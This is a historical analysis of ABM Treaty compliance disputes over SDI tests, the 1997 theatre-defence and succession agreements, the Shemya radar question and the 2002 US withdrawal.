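In a 1988 memorandum, the Pentagon justified approving the test partly on the grounds that the laser turned slowly. This was a real handicap, because a missile crossing the laser's view 500 kilometres away at 5 kilometres per second moves through more than half a degree every second, and the laser must follow it to burn through its skin. The Pentagon added that the laser needed at least half an hour to prepare, and that its batteries would run for half an hour and then take a day to recharge. It also said the laser could not destroy many missiles in the short time a real attack would allow.

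The standard in that last argument was wrong. An interceptor missile destroys one target at most, so a laser that can destroy one missile may be able to substitute for an interceptor. The argument about batteries was no better, since American officials would hardly have accepted a mobile Soviet ABM radar just because its batteries ran down quickly.

The targets were also a problem. The Pentagon planned to use rockets that accelerated downwards, and argued that this was not a test in an ABM mode because strategic missiles accelerate upwards while their engines burn. But the laser would still have to find, follow and damage a burning rocket. Of the four disputed projects, Zenith Star had the weakest legal case. Ashton Carter, a Harvard physicist who had written a classified report on SDI testing and the treaty, said in 1988 that it was "very unclear" how the test could comply. In early 1990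 the SDI office's new director, General George Monahan, suggested making Zenith Star more powerful, "something closer to a weapons-grade prototype".

### Interceptors that never reached orbit

Brilliant Pebbles were small interceptors that would orbit the Earth, find Soviet missiles with their own sensors and destroy them by collision. The SDI office planned about a dozen test flights between 1990 and 1992, with attempts to hit strategic missiles starting in mid-1991.

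Article V banned testing space-based interceptors, so the designers chose to launch each one from a fixed site at Kwajalein. It would rise into space and attack its target while falling back to Earth, without entering orbit. The United States had taken "space-based" to mean "in orbit" since long before SDI, and the treaty permitted interceptor tests at Kwajalein. The Pentagon accepted that even a test of this kind could not use a full prototype of an orbital interceptor, so it planned to leave out the main rocket and let the interceptor drop onto its target.

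Lofting itself was probably lawful, but a country that had tested its interceptors this way might need only a few more tests before deploying them in orbit.

The sensors raised a separate legal problem. They could guide the interceptor without an ABM radar, so they arguably replaced one, and engineers would test them against real missiles. The secret understanding of 1978 reportedly required the two governments to discuss such self-guided interceptors, but as of 1990 the United States had refused.

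### Lawful limits that nobody could check

The Pentagon had a serious defence of these tests. Each design choice was meant to comply with a specific phrase in the treaty, and a state has no duty to obey restrictions it did not accept. The drafters had deliberately left research unrestricted. The Soviet Union had also made use of what the text allowed, as in the SA-5 case. The United States described its experiments in reports to Congress, while the Soviet Union published nothing comparable about its own.

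The Strategic Defense Initiative Organization estimated that following the narrow interpretation would add about $3 billion to the cost of preparing a first system for full-scale development. It also expected to be less confident that the system would work when it decided whether to begin that development. The estimate depended on the disputed claim that rockets in orbit were based on other physical principles, but it shows that the Pentagon regarded the restrictions as a real constraint.

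The main objection is that the Soviet Union had to take several of these limits on trust.

| Project | Claimed limit | What Soviet sensors could probably observe |
|---|---|---|
| Delta 180 | Slow interceptor | Its speed, by radar |
| Delta 180 | Dependence on a beacon | The beacon's signal, but not whether the interceptor needed it |
| Airborne Optical Adjunct | Narrow view and limited tracking | Very little |
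| Zenith Star | Slow turning | Very little without an inspection |
| Zenith Star | Downward-accelerating targets | The targets' flight |
| Brilliant Pebbles | Never in orbit | The whole flight path |

A planned early-warning satellite had the same problem. In 1985 the Pentagon said the satellite might measure the plumes of rising missiles, "but not in real time", so it would be useless for directing interceptors. That limit depended on computers and radio links, and the Pentagon could improve the computers before the next launch without any change visible from the ground.

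If the United States could call a device harmless because of something hidden inside it, the Soviet Union could do the same. American analysts would then have had to accept Soviet assurances about a laser in orbit, even though the Soviet government had claimed that the Krasnoyarsk radar was for tracking objects in space. The Reagan administration was not inclined to trust such assurances. It had called a few unassembled radar parts at Gomel a violation, while finding all of its own tests compliant.

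### Scowcroft's test

In 1988 Brent Scowcroft criticised standards that allowed a test because the hardware was too weak or the target resembled a satellite. Scowcroft, who became President George H. W. Bush's national security adviser the following year, proposed asking instead, "Would we raise objections if we saw the Soviets conducting the same test?"

The question is useful because it makes a government look at its own experiment from outside. A Pentagon lawyer knew how slowly Zenith Star turned, but an American analyst watching a Soviet version would have seen a bright laser firing at rockets in space. By this standard, Zenith Star clearly fails and Delta 181 probably passes. Brilliant Pebbles probably fails too, even though lofting may have been lawful, because the United States would have worried about how soon the Soviet Union could put such interceptors in orbit.

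That last result also shows that Scowcroft's question does not settle what the treaty means. Governments object to lawful conduct when it frightens them. The answer also depends on which administration is asked. One that saw violations everywhere would have to give up almost all its own tests, while one that badly wanted to run a test could say it would not mind the Soviets running the same one.

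The same test can also be more dangerous in one country than in the other. In 1983 and 1984 the United States launched experimental interceptors on two stages of the Minuteman I, a missile it no longer deployed. The Soviet Union complained that this gave intercontinental missiles an ABM role. The United States reasonably replied that the rockets were heavily modified and looked different. But if the Soviet Union had used its SS-11 missile in the same way, it would have had hundreds more available to convert.

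Asking whether a test would alarm the United States if the Soviet Union ran it is therefore better for spotting possible problems than for deciding whether the test broke the treaty. If the answer was yes and the treaty's text was unclear, the two governments could try to agree on a clearer rule in the SCC. Schneiter, who had worked on arms control at the Pentagon, noted in *Implications of the Strategic Defense Initiative for the ABM Treaty* (1986) that they had done this in the SA-5 case once they had a specific activity to discuss. By the late 1980s the Pentagon was instead settling such questions alone and in secret.

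### The Pentagon as its own judge

Under a directive of January 1973, the Defense Department decided whether its own programmes complied with the treaty. If a project's compliance was in doubt, it could not enter testing until an under secretary of defence cleared it. By 1988 this was the Under Secretary for Acquisition, who was responsible for developing and buying weapons. He consulted the department's lawyers, its policy office and the military chiefs. The armed services and the SDI office certified their own compliance every quarter.

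The people who ran this system understood the technology and could change a design before anyone built it, and they did make engineers give up useful tests. The system was probably better than the process in Moscow, where the military seems to have made decisions such as the one on Krasnoyarsk with little outside advice.

The official who decided whether a test was legal was also responsible for delivering the programme. SDI's managers wanted impressive demonstrations to keep Congress interested, so they had a reason to run tests as close to the treaty's limits as they could. Outsiders could not easily check the legal reasoning, because many of the definitions and technical details were secret. Gerard Smith said in 1985 that the administration's report on SDI's compliance read like "the work of expert tax lawyers".

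In 1989 even the Pentagon's own Defense Science Board, a panel of outside advisers, warned that the design of the planned early-warning satellite was "raising ABM Treaty problems". Critics wanted the State Department and the arms control agency to have a formal share in the decisions, and wanted the government to publish its definitions. These changes would have brought in officials who weren't responsible for building weapons, and let Congress see which meaning of "component" the Pentagon was using. The judgments still would not have been neutral, since all these agencies served the same president.

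### What became of the tests

The Airborne Optical Adjunct observed missile tests in the Pacific during the 1990s. Zenith Star never reached orbit. The SDI office flew early Brilliant Pebbles hardware three times between 1990 and 1992 without hitting a missile, and the Clinton administration ended the programme in 1993.

Congress cut $1.6 billion from the Pentagon's 1988 request for the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), and the SDI Organization expected the cut to delay full-scale development by one to two years. After the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, a costly defence against thousands of its missiles became much harder to justify. Washington and Moscow never agreed on how bright a laser had to be, or how much an infrared sensor had to do, before it counted as an ABM component.

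## Drawing a line between theatre and strategic defences, 1993–2000

In the 1990s the United States and Russia agreed on a numerical threshold for missiles, which they had never done for lasers and sensors. The ABM Treaty limited only defences against "strategic ballistic missiles". Each country could build as many defences as it liked against theatre missiles, which have a shorter range and are used within one region, as long as it did not test those defences in an ABM mode or give them the capability to counter strategic missiles. But the drafters had not specified how far or how fast a missile had to fly to count as strategic.

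According to the Congressional Research Service, the 1972 negotiators understood strategic missiles to be the ones that the Interim Agreement froze. The land-based ones had a range of at least 5,500 kilometres, the distance between the nearest corners of the two countries' mainlands. Submarines could sail much closer, so the Interim Agreement also covered the Soviet SS-N-5, a submarine missile with a range of only 1,400 kilometres. On a literal reading, any defence against a missile with a longer range than the SS-N-5 could therefore count as an ABM system. The Pentagon also had a rule of thumb from John Foster, its research director in 1972. Lawyers looked more closely at any test with a target faster than 2 kilometres per second or an interception above 40 kilometres.

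This gap in the treaty became urgent after the Cold War. In the Gulf War of 1991, Iraq fired dozens of Scud missiles at Israel and Saudi Arabia, and American Patriot interceptors performed poorly against them. Other countries had missiles that flew much further, such as China's CSS-2, which had a range of 3,500 kilometres. The Pentagon was developing faster interceptors to stop these longer-range missiles. The Army's THAAD would reach about 2.8 kilometres per second, and designs for the Navy's Theater-Wide system would reach 4 to 4.8 kilometres per second. A faster interceptor can reach more distant targets in the same time, so it can protect a larger area. Russia feared that the United States would use these interceptors against Russian strategic missiles.

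### Four years of bargaining

In late 1993 the Clinton administration proposed that an interceptor should count as an ABM interceptor only if it had a demonstrated ability to destroy a target moving faster than 5 kilometres per second. Russia wanted to set the limit at 3 kilometres per second, and to treat any interceptor that itself flew faster than that as an ABM interceptor, whatever its target. It also rejected the word "demonstrated", because an interceptor might work against strategic missiles even if no one had tested it against them.

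In 1994 the Americans offered to accept the 3-kilometre-per-second speed limit for land-based interceptors, while keeping the right to test faster sea-based ones a few times a year. After Republicans won control of Congress that November, their leaders urged Clinton to suspend the talks, and he went back to proposing limits only on the targets used in tests. Clinton and Boris Yeltsin broke the deadlock at Helsinki in March 1997. Russia gave up its demand for a limit on interceptor speed, and the United States accepted a ban on theatre interceptors in space.

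Negotiators signed the results in New York on 26 September 1997. The Standing Consultative Commission's *First Agreed Statement* (1997) covers interceptors that fly no faster than 3 kilometres per second, and its *Second Agreed Statement* (1997) covers faster ones.

| | Interceptors up to 3 km/s | Faster interceptors |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum target speed in tests | 5 km/s | 5 km/s |
| Maximum target range in tests | 3,500 km | 3,500 km |
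| If tests stay within these limits | The system automatically complies with Article VI | Each country judges whether its own system complies |
| Basing in space | Not covered | Banned |
| American systems | Improved Patriot, THAAD, Navy Area | Navy Theater-Wide |

The threshold of 3 kilometres per second only determined which of the two statements applied, though some critics in Washington believed it was a speed limit. The negotiators also agreed to treat every space-based interceptor as faster than the threshold, so that nobody could avoid the ban on space basing by building a slow one.

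### Why the two target limits nearly coincide

A missile's range depends mainly on its speed when its engines stop. For a given range there is a minimum speed, which the missile needs if it follows the most efficient path. If φ is the angle between the launch point and the target as seen from the centre of the Earth, that speed is given by

v² = (GM/R) · 2 sin(φ/2) / (1 + sin(φ/2))

Here G is the gravitational constant, and M and R are the Earth's mass and radius. GM/R is about 62.6 when speeds are in kilometres per second. For a range of 3,500 kilometres, φ is 3,500 divided by 6,371, or 0.549 radians, and sin(φ/2) is 0.271. The fraction is then 0.427, so v² is 26.7 and v is about 5.2 kilometres per second.

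| Range | Minimum speed | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 km | 3.0 km/s | Russia's first proposal for target speed |
| 1,400 km | 3.5 km/s | The Soviet SS-N-5 |
| 3,500 km | 5.2 km/s | The range limit of 1997 |
| 5,500 km | 6.1 km/s | The shortest land-based strategic range |
| 10,000 km | 7.2 km/s | A typical intercontinental missile |

The formula treats the missile as if it were thrown from the ground in a vacuum. A real missile's engines stop well above the ground and some way along its path, so it needs slightly less speed than the formula gives. For an ordinary flight, the speed limit of 5 kilometres per second and the range limit of 3,500 kilometres are therefore almost equivalent.

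The speed limit mattered more than the range limit, because a range limit alone would have allowed tests against very fast targets. An intercontinental missile fired almost straight up could land a few hundred kilometres away and still come down at about 7 kilometres per second. The range limit added little, though range is easy to establish from where a missile takes off and lands.

The negotiators also agreed to measure speed relative to the ground. At the equator, the Earth's surface moves east at almost half a kilometre per second, so a missile flying east moves faster relative to the stars than to the ground. With a limit of 5 kilometres per second, that difference could have started another dispute.

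### What the numbers settled

The agreement judged slower systems by the speed of the targets they were tested against, rather than by what their interceptors might be capable of. A foreign radar can measure a target's speed, whereas during the SDI disputes the Soviet Union had no way to check how slowly an American laser turned. The agreement also moved the threshold from the obsolete SS-N-5 to a point between most theatre missiles and modern strategic ones.

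Tests against slower targets did not show how well an interceptor would work against faster ones. Some arms control experts argued that a system able to hit targets at 5 kilometres per second would also have significant capability at 7, because its performance would decline gradually. In an invented example, a radar first detects a warhead 1,000 kilometres away. At 5 kilometres per second, the warhead arrives in 200 seconds, long enough for an interceptor averaging 2.5 kilometres per second to fly 500 kilometres. At 7 kilometres per second, it arrives in 143 seconds, and the interceptor can fly about 360 kilometres. By this crude estimate, the area the interceptor can defend shrinks by about half, which is a serious loss but leaves some defence.

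Satellites could make up some of that loss. According to the State Department's *Fact Sheet on First Agreed Statement* (1997), a slower system could use them to direct its search without affecting its legal status. With the same interceptor, a battery that received word of a warhead before its own radar could detect it would have more time to respond.

The second statement left more open, because a country with faster interceptors still had to decide for itself whether they complied with Article VI, using the secret 1978 definition of a test in an ABM mode. The State Department's *Fact Sheet on Second Agreed Statement on ABM Treaty* (1997) called this a "national responsibility". The United States had already certified Navy Theater-Wide as compliant. Russia could raise its concerns in the SCC, and some Russian observers thought that faster systems needed agreement there before deployment.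 The Clinton administration denied that Russia had a veto. The statement's text supports the American view, since it requires the parties only to "hold consultations and discuss".

In the preamble to the second statement, the governments also promised not to deploy theatre defences that would pose a "realistic threat" to each other's strategic forces. Critics correctly objected that this wording was weaker than the treaty's, which forbade giving a non-ABM system the capability to counter even one strategic missile. But the treaty was meant to preserve each side's ability to retaliate, which a few theatre interceptors could not have threatened while Russia had thousands of warheads. The problem with the new standard was that it depended on how many interceptors the United States deployed and where, and Washington had refused to limit either.

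No numerical limit could separate theatre interceptors in space from strategic ones either. A long-range missile spends more time above the atmosphere than a short-range one, so an interceptor in orbit can hit it more easily. Any satellite weapon that worked against theatre missiles would also work against strategic ones, so the negotiators banned them all.

American opponents feared that the Pentagon would "dumb down" its weapons to avoid arguments with Russia. The governments had exchanged statements that they had no plans for certain activities, such as building land-based interceptors faster than 5.5 kilometres per second, and critics expected these statements to come to be treated as bans. The statements were not binding, and no American programme of the time exceeded the figures in them. The fear was still reasonable, because the Pentagon had previously weakened its SDI experiments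 to comply with the treaty.

### Who had inherited the treaty?

The Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. The next month Russia announced that it had taken over all Soviet treaties, and the Bush administration agreed, according to Rhinelander (1999) in testimony to a Senate subcommittee. But parts of the Soviet warning and missile defence network were now in other countries. Ukraine had two early-warning radars, and Latvia, Azerbaijan and Kazakhstan had one each. Kazakhstan also had the ABM test range at Sary Shagan. Russia was building another radar in Belarus to replace the Latvian one. If Russia were the only successor, the new radar would be outside its national territory and break the periphery rule.

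The *Memorandum of Understanding* (1997), which Secretary of State Madeleine Albright signed with the foreign ministers of Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, would have made those four states joint successors. The treaty would have treated their combined land as one national territory with one periphery. They would have shared a single ABM area and fifteen test launchers, and could have kept using the radars in Latvia and Azerbaijan if those countries consented.

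The Clinton administration argued that this merely restored the original arrangement and did not need the Senate's approval. Many senators replied that redrawing the territory and adding parties changed the treaty. Their opponents suspected another motive, because a vote on the memorandum would let the Senate judge the whole treaty, and 34 senators could block approval. The Heritage Foundation's *Six Reasons Why Arms Control Advocates Are Wrong* argued that the treaty was no longer in force, because Russia was a new state and could not inherit it without American consent. Rhinelander thought Russia's succession needed no vote in either parliament. His view fits the fact that the two governments went on treating each other as bound.

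The problem with having four successors was that Belarus alone could now block an amendment that Russia had accepted, because changes to the treaty needed every party's consent. Some critics feared instead that the four would outvote the United States when it wanted to relax the treaty, but blocking a change did not require a majority.

In May 1997 the Senate approved an unrelated agreement on conventional forces in Europe, but would not let Clinton ratify it until he certified that he would submit the memorandum. Carl Levin objected to this condition in the Senate (Levin 1997, *Flank Document Agreement to the CFE Treaty*), but the administration did not have the votes to defeat it and gave way. The administration had already agreed to submit the two statements on theatre defences.

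Clinton then waited for the Russian parliament to approve START II, a treaty to cut long-range weapons. The parliament approved it in April 2000, but on conditions that included American ratification of the 1997 agreements. Jesse Helms, the Republican chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, said he would not consider any arms agreement with Russia while Clinton was president, according to Disarmament Diplomacy's *Nuclear Controversies Abound in Wake of Clinton Visit to Europe* (2000). Clinton never submitted the package to the Senate.

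The memorandum could take effect only when all five states had ratified it, and the two statements would take effect with it. Russia approved the memorandum in 2000 and Ukraine in January 2001. The Arms Control Association's *Ukraine Ratifies ABM Succession MOU* reported that Belarus and Kazakhstan had not yet done so. Efforts to bring the package into force ended after the United States left the treaty in 2002. The delay did not hold up American theatre defences, because the Pentagon had already approved them under its own review.

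### When does building a radar break the treaty?

By then the two governments had a bigger disagreement. The United States was planning a national missile defence against a small attack from a country such as North Korea, starting with interceptors in Alaska and a battle-management radar on Shemya Island. This plan clearly conflicted with the treaty, even without a speed calculation. Rhinelander pointed out that the radar would stand outside any permitted ABM area, and that a site in central Alaska was at neither the capital nor a missile field. Russia refused to amend the treaty, so the United States would have to abandon the plan or withdraw.

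The Pentagon wanted the system working by 2005. Because Shemya's building season is short, the Pentagon needed to award contracts in the autumn of 2000 and start work the following spring. The treaty required six months' notice of withdrawal. Clinton's lawyers therefore had to decide at what stage of construction the United States would be in breach.

Lawyers from the National Security Council, the State Department, the Pentagon and the Joint Chiefs of Staff drew up options for him, according to AFP's *Clinton Gets ABM Treaty And Deployment Options Spelled Out* (2000). A military spokesman called them "points along a continuum". CBS News' *Split Over Missile Shield Plan*, drawing on the New York Times, described three:

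- **First concrete:** The breach would begin in May 2001, so Clinton would have to give notice of withdrawal around the end of his term.
- **Finished foundation:** The breach would begin in late 2001 or 2002.
- **Rails:** The breach would begin in 2002, when workers laid the rails on which the radar would turn.

Defense Secretary William Cohen preferred the third reading. According to AIP's *Defense Secretary Cohen on Upcoming Missile Defense Decision* (2000), he told senators in July that pouring concrete might not breach the treaty but laying the rails would. He added that the Russians would probably call it a violation "the minute you cut down a tree". Senior State Department aides disagreed with his reading.

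All three options were more lenient than the position the United States had taken over Krasnoyarsk. Disarmament Diplomacy reported that the Reagan administration had told Moscow that any work on a forbidden system was a violation. A Pentagon official answered "Better lawyers" when asked how the new advice could be so different.

There was a case for the later dates. The treaty banned deployment without defining it, and a concrete slab alone could not do a radar's job of tracking warheads. The United States had also announced what it was building, whereas the Soviet government had given a false account of its radar at Krasnoyarsk. A president who could start work without breaking the treaty would have more time to negotiate with Russia.

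But openness about the radar's purpose weakened the legal case, because it left no innocent use to argue about. The third option would also have helped the Soviet Union in 1983. The Krasnoyarsk radar had fixed faces and no rails, so the nearest equivalent was installing its equipment, and Moscow could have called the empty buildings legal. If Russia had later claimed the same right, the United States would have lost much of its warning time.

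Clinton avoided the choice on 1 September 2000, when he announced in *Remarks at Georgetown University* (Clinton, 2000) that he would not authorise deployment. His main reason was that the technology was unproven. The Pentagon had held three of nineteen planned interception tests, the last two had failed, and the interceptor's real booster rocket had not flown. He also wanted more time to talk to Russia and to the NATO allies whose territory the system would use. He said waiting would do little harm because experts now expected the system to be ready in 2006 or 2007 even if work began at once.

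Cohen had reportedly urged Clinton only days earlier to award the Shemya contracts, according to the Arms Control Association's *Clinton Says No to NMD As Program Lags*. Clinton's national security adviser, Samuel Berger, said there would be no construction on the island for the time being. He told reporters in the White House's *Press Briefing by National Security Advisor Sandy Berger* (2000) that the question of "when is breach breach" was now "kind of mooted".

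## The 2002 withdrawal, and how far the earlier disputes explain it

George W. Bush took office in January 2001 wanting a much larger missile defence than the one Clinton had declined to authorise. Less than eleven months later he gave notice that the United States would leave the treaty.

### Talks without a bargain

Clinton had asked Russia to amend the treaty so that the United States could put 100 interceptors at one site in Alaska. Bush ordered a review of that plan. In a speech on 1 May 2001 he said he wanted several layers of defence, with weapons on land, at sea and possibly in space. According to Kile's *Ballistic missile defence and nuclear arms control*, Bush saw particular advantages in hitting missiles while their engines were still burning, before they could release decoys. Article V banned developing or testing missile defences on ships, aircraft or satellites. A small amendment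 like Clinton's would not have been enough to permit them, and Bush's officials proposed that the two countries leave the treaty together.

Bush met the Russian president, Vladimir Putin, four times between June and November. In July they agreed to discuss missile defences together with cuts in offensive weapons. Many observers expected a trade in which Russia would relax the treaty and the United States would reduce its long-range forces to a level that Russia could afford to match. But in August John Bolton, the under secretary of state for arms control, reportedly told Russian officials that they had until November to agree to withdraw jointly. The White House denied that this was an ultimatum, though Bush said he would withdraw "at a time convenient to America".

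Russian officials complained that the Americans would not say what kind of defence they planned to build. They expected serious talks to take at least a year, which looked to American officials like stalling. In September the Russian defence minister, Sergei Ivanov, said that Moscow could accept changes to the treaty if they left intact its main part, the ban on a national missile defence. This gave some room for more testing, but Bush wanted a national defence.

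### The postponed tests and 11 September

In June the American defence secretary, Donald Rumsfeld, had warned NATO allies that the Pentagon's tests would soon be "bumping up" against the treaty, and that the treaty would not stop them. But in October he postponed three tests that would have violated it. In one of them, Kile reports, a ship's Aegis radar was to track an interceptor while a radar at Vandenberg Air Force Base in California tracked the target, a strategic missile. The treaty banned sea-based ABM radars and allowed a radar like the one at Vandenberg to track strategic missiles only at an ABM test range. The United States had itself pressed for strict rules on what radars could track during tests, after Soviet SA-5 radars tracked missiles into Sary Shagan in the 1970s.

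The postponement kept the United States in compliance with the treaty and avoided a quarrel just before Putin's visit in November. It also gave the administration a concrete example of the treaty interfering with its plans, which may have been one reason for the decision.

By then the attacks of 11 September had removed the main obstacle in Congress, a provision that Senate Democrats had added to the annual defence bill. It would have barred the Pentagon from tests that violated the treaty unless Congress approved them, similar to the restriction that had blocked tests under the broad interpretation in 1987. About a week after the attacks, Senator Carl Levin agreed to drop the provision so that the two parties could present a united front. The attacks also made voters more willing to pay for defence, and they brought Russia and the United States together in the war in Afghanistan, which gave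 Putin a reason to avoid a break.

The September 11 attacks probably made withdrawal easier but did not cause it. Bush had already announced in August 2001 that he meant to leave the treaty. The hijackers used airliners, which a missile defence could not have stopped, and critics of the programme said the attacks showed that missile defence was the wrong priority.

The last high-level talks, held around the summit of 11–13 November in Washington and at Bush's ranch in Crawford, Texas, reportedly broke down over testing. Russia would not agree to unrestricted tests and wanted to review the American programme one element at a time. The administration refused because it thought this would let Moscow veto any test it considered illegal. Putin later said that Russia had been ready to modify the treaty but that the Americans would only discuss how to leave it. Rumsfeld largely confirmed this. Boese's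 *Bush Announces U.S. Intent to Withdraw From ABM Treaty* reports him as saying that there had been a number of American proposals, but that the two sides had spent "the better part of the year" looking for a way to withdraw together.

### What the notice said

On 13 December 2001 the State Department sent a diplomatic note to Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine, which would have shared the Soviet Union's place in the treaty under the unratified memorandum of 1997. Article XV required a withdrawing party to decide that "extraordinary events" related to the treaty's subject had jeopardised its supreme interests, describe those events, and give six months' notice. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Withdrawal from the ABM Treaty* (2002), such conditions are fairly standard in modern arms control treaties but uncommon in other treaties.

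The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Withdrawal From the ABM Treaty* reprints the note, which listed these events:

- Since 1972 a number of states and other groups had acquired weapons of mass destruction or were trying to.
- Some of them were prepared to use these weapons against the United States, as had "recently been demonstrated".
- A number of states were developing ballistic missiles, including long-range ones, to deliver them.

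American officials wrote that relations with Russia were now "cooperative rather than adversarial" and did not accuse Russia of violating the treaty. Bush took the same position in his speech that morning, *Remarks Announcing the United States Withdrawal From the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty* (2001). He called the treaty one of the last vestiges of the Cold War and mentioned neither Krasnoyarsk nor any other compliance dispute. By contrast, when the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, it gave a Russian violation as its reason.

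The second event on the list was the weakest ground for withdrawal. The note did not say what had been demonstrated, but Bush's speech pointed to 11 September, when the attackers had no missiles. The third fitted Article XV much better, because long-range missiles were the treaty's subject. Senator Joseph Biden doubted that any of these threats jeopardised the country's supreme interests, but said this objection would make a "nice legal argument" and probably not stop the president. Moscow did not contest the legal basis for withdrawal. In a televised reply, reprinted in the Acronym Institute's *US Withdrawal from ABM Treaty, December 13*, Putin called the decision mistaken but accepted that the treaty allowed either side to withdraw in exceptional circumstances.

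### The challenge in Congress and the courts

Opponents in Congress acted only when the six months had almost run out. In early June 2002 Senator Russ Feingold tried and failed to open a Senate debate on the withdrawal, according to The Nation's *Denied Permission to Sue, Feingold Still Pushes ABM Treaty Fight*. On 6 June Representative Dennis Kucinich offered a resolution that Bush should seek Congress's approval. The Speaker ruled that the House could not consider it at that time, and members voted 254 to 169 to set aside an appeal against his ruling. Five days later Kucinich and 30 other members sued the president, and another member joined the suit afterwards.

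They argued that the Constitution makes treaties part of the law of the land, so a president cannot end one alone, just as he cannot repeal a statute alone. The government answered that the Constitution gives the president control of foreign relations and that two centuries of practice supported him. In an earlier case, Senator Barry Goldwater and other members of Congress had sued President Carter for ending a defence treaty with Taiwan. An appeals court sided with Carter in 1979, but the Supreme Court ordered the case dismissed, with no majority agreeing on the reason.

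The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, two days after Kucinich filed his suit. On 30 December, Judge Bates dismissed the case, *Kucinich v. Bush*, without deciding whether Bush had acted constitutionally. Bates held that any injury was to Congress as an institution, which the 32 members who sued could not claim as their own, and that ending a treaty was a political question that courts could not resolve. The Arms Control Association reported that the members decided in January 2003 not to appeal.

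Congress could therefore have done much more about the withdrawal than individual members could, for example by keeping the restriction on tests that Levin dropped in September 2001.

### Did the United States have to leave when it did?

The administration's main argument was that the world had changed. It feared that a state such as North Korea or Iraq might not be deterred by the threat of retaliation. Some officials also worried that such a state might attack its neighbours, believing that a few long-range missiles would keep the United States from intervening. In either case, a small defence could be useful even if it could not stop a Russian attack. If Russia was no longer an enemy, the administration saw little reason to preserve a treaty that kept both countries vulnerable to each other's missiles.

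The treaty did obstruct some of the Pentagon's plans.

| Plan in 2001 | Position under the treaty |
|---|---|
| Interception tests of ground-based interceptors at Kwajalein | Allowed |
| Tracking an interceptor with a ship's radar | Banned |
| Five interceptor silos at Fort Greely, Alaska, for storage and emergency use | Very hard to justify |
| Testing interceptors against long-range missiles from ships or aircraft, or in orbit | Banned |
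| A defence of the whole country | Banned |

Fort Greely is the doubtful case because the treaty let each side establish new test ranges. But the Pentagon planned to fire its test missiles from Kodiak Island, several hundred kilometres away, and officials said the silos at Fort Greely could provide an emergency defence. Those plans sound more like deployment than testing. Congress approved money for the work in December 2001, and the Pentagon wanted to finish the whole test complex by the end of 2004.

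Opponents replied that the United States could have kept testing for years without leaving. Levin and Biden said the treaty did not limit any test the Pentagon needed at the time. On the day the withdrawal took effect, Senator Jack Reed described the technologies that would have violated the treaty as "mere concepts that are years away", according to the Arms Control Association. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, accepted that a limited defence might eventually require withdrawal, but thought the decision premature because testing was still at an early stage.

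The test record largely supports them. The ground-based interceptor was the most advanced part of the programme, and it hit its target in July and December 2001, while the treaty was still in force. Both targets carried a radio beacon that helped guide the interceptor close to them. A Pentagon report finished in August 2000 had found the technology too immature to show how well the system would work or when it would be ready. Engineers therefore still had a great deal to learn from tests that the treaty allowed.

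But the opponents' argument is stronger for the tests than for the silos, because the treaty would have become an obstacle at Fort Greely within a year or two. The Pentagon could have waited for better interceptors before building there, as many critics wanted, but it had decided to deploy parts of the system as they became available.

Whether Russia would have amended the treaty also depends on what the amendment was for. Ivanov's offer suggests that Russia might have accepted wider testing. But it had refused even Clinton's single site in 2000, and Ivanov was still ruling out a national defence in September 2001. A longer negotiation might therefore have saved the treaty for a few years, but it would probably not have given Bush the national defence he wanted.

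The missile threat developed more slowly than the administration feared. In December 2001, Putin said that rogue states did not have strategic missiles and were unlikely ever to have them. North Korea proved him wrong when it tested its first intercontinental missile in 2017, but by then the United States had had about fifteen years to build a defence.

Other governments worried about the precedent. Ivanov asked why other countries should honour their agreements if one country did not. This was unfair in one respect, since the treaty allowed the United States to withdraw, and it had postponed tests to avoid a breach. He had more of a point about durability, because a treaty of "unlimited duration" had lasted only as long as both governments wanted it. Two weeks before the notice, the UN General Assembly had voted 82 to 5, with 62 abstentions, for preserving the treaty.

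Russia and China reacted much more mildly than many Europeans had feared. Putin said that Russia had long had the means to get past missile defences, so the withdrawal did not threaten its security. Ivanov called the American system a "myth". Their calm makes sense because, although the notice period was only six months, the United States would need many years to build anything that could stop hundreds of Russian warheads. China had more reason to worry, since it had far fewer missiles. But its government said little, partly because American officials had assured it that China was not the target and had put off selling advanced missile defences to Taiwan.

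### Had the disputes worn the treaty down?

The most serious compliance disputes had ended at least eight years before Bush gave notice of withdrawal, and he did not use these disputes to justify leaving. The Soviet Union had admitted the Krasnoyarsk violation in 1989, and the United States had returned to the narrow interpretation in 1993. This timing does not fit well with the idea that twenty years of accusations and reinterpretations gradually destroyed confidence in the treaty.

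Bush also wanted a national missile defence, which Article I banned. That ban would have stood in his way even if both sides had observed the treaty perfectly, with no Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk and no legal opinion from Sofaer. Reviving the broad interpretation would not have helped him, because his most advanced weapon was an ordinary interceptor missile guided by radars on the ground.

There are still several ways in which the disputes might have contributed.

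The earlier disputes may have weakened support for the treaty in Congress. Presidents had publicly reported Soviet violations for years, which gave senators less reason to defend the agreement later. But in 1987 many of the senators who condemned the Krasnoyarsk radar also defended the treaty, and they used the violation to argue for stricter observance. Kile dates the consensus for missile defence to the late 1990s, when Congress worried about more states acquiring missiles. North Korea fired a rocket over Japan in 1998, and the following year Congress voted overwhelmingly to deploy a national missile defence as soon as the technology allowed.

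The disputes may also have kept together a group of people who wanted missile defences. The Heritage Foundation's *The 10th Anniversary of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty Withdrawal*, the record of a 2012 event, opens with a speaker greeting many people who had worked to overturn the treaty. He traced the foundation's work on missile defence to the early 1980s and recalled a 1995 report that recommended withdrawal. The Krasnoyarsk radar and the broad interpretation gave these campaigners arguments and a cause, but they did not create the campaign, since Reagan announced SDI four months before American analysts found the radar.

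The disputes most plausibly contributed to the withdrawal by leaving the treaty's text out of date. While the two governments argued about the broad interpretation, they set no thresholds for sensors and lasers, and the 1997 agreements on theatre defences never took effect. So in November 2001 the negotiators were still arguing about who would judge whether a test was legal, which the SCC had never settled. With clear thresholds, Russia might not have needed to examine every test, and the administration might have feared a veto less.

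Better definitions would probably have delayed the withdrawal at most, because they would have dealt only with tests, and Bush wanted a missile defence. The old disputes were also not the main reason the 1997 agreements failed. Senators who opposed the agreements wanted national missile defences, and many did not want an improved treaty.

Some kinds of evidence could separate these explanations better than the public speeches do.

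| Evidence | If the disputes mattered | If they did not |
|---|---|---|
| White House papers from 2001 | Advisers cite past Soviet cheating or the failures of the SCC | Advisers cite new missile states and the test schedule |
| Senators' records | Supporters turn against the treaty during the 1980s | They turn against it after about 1998 |
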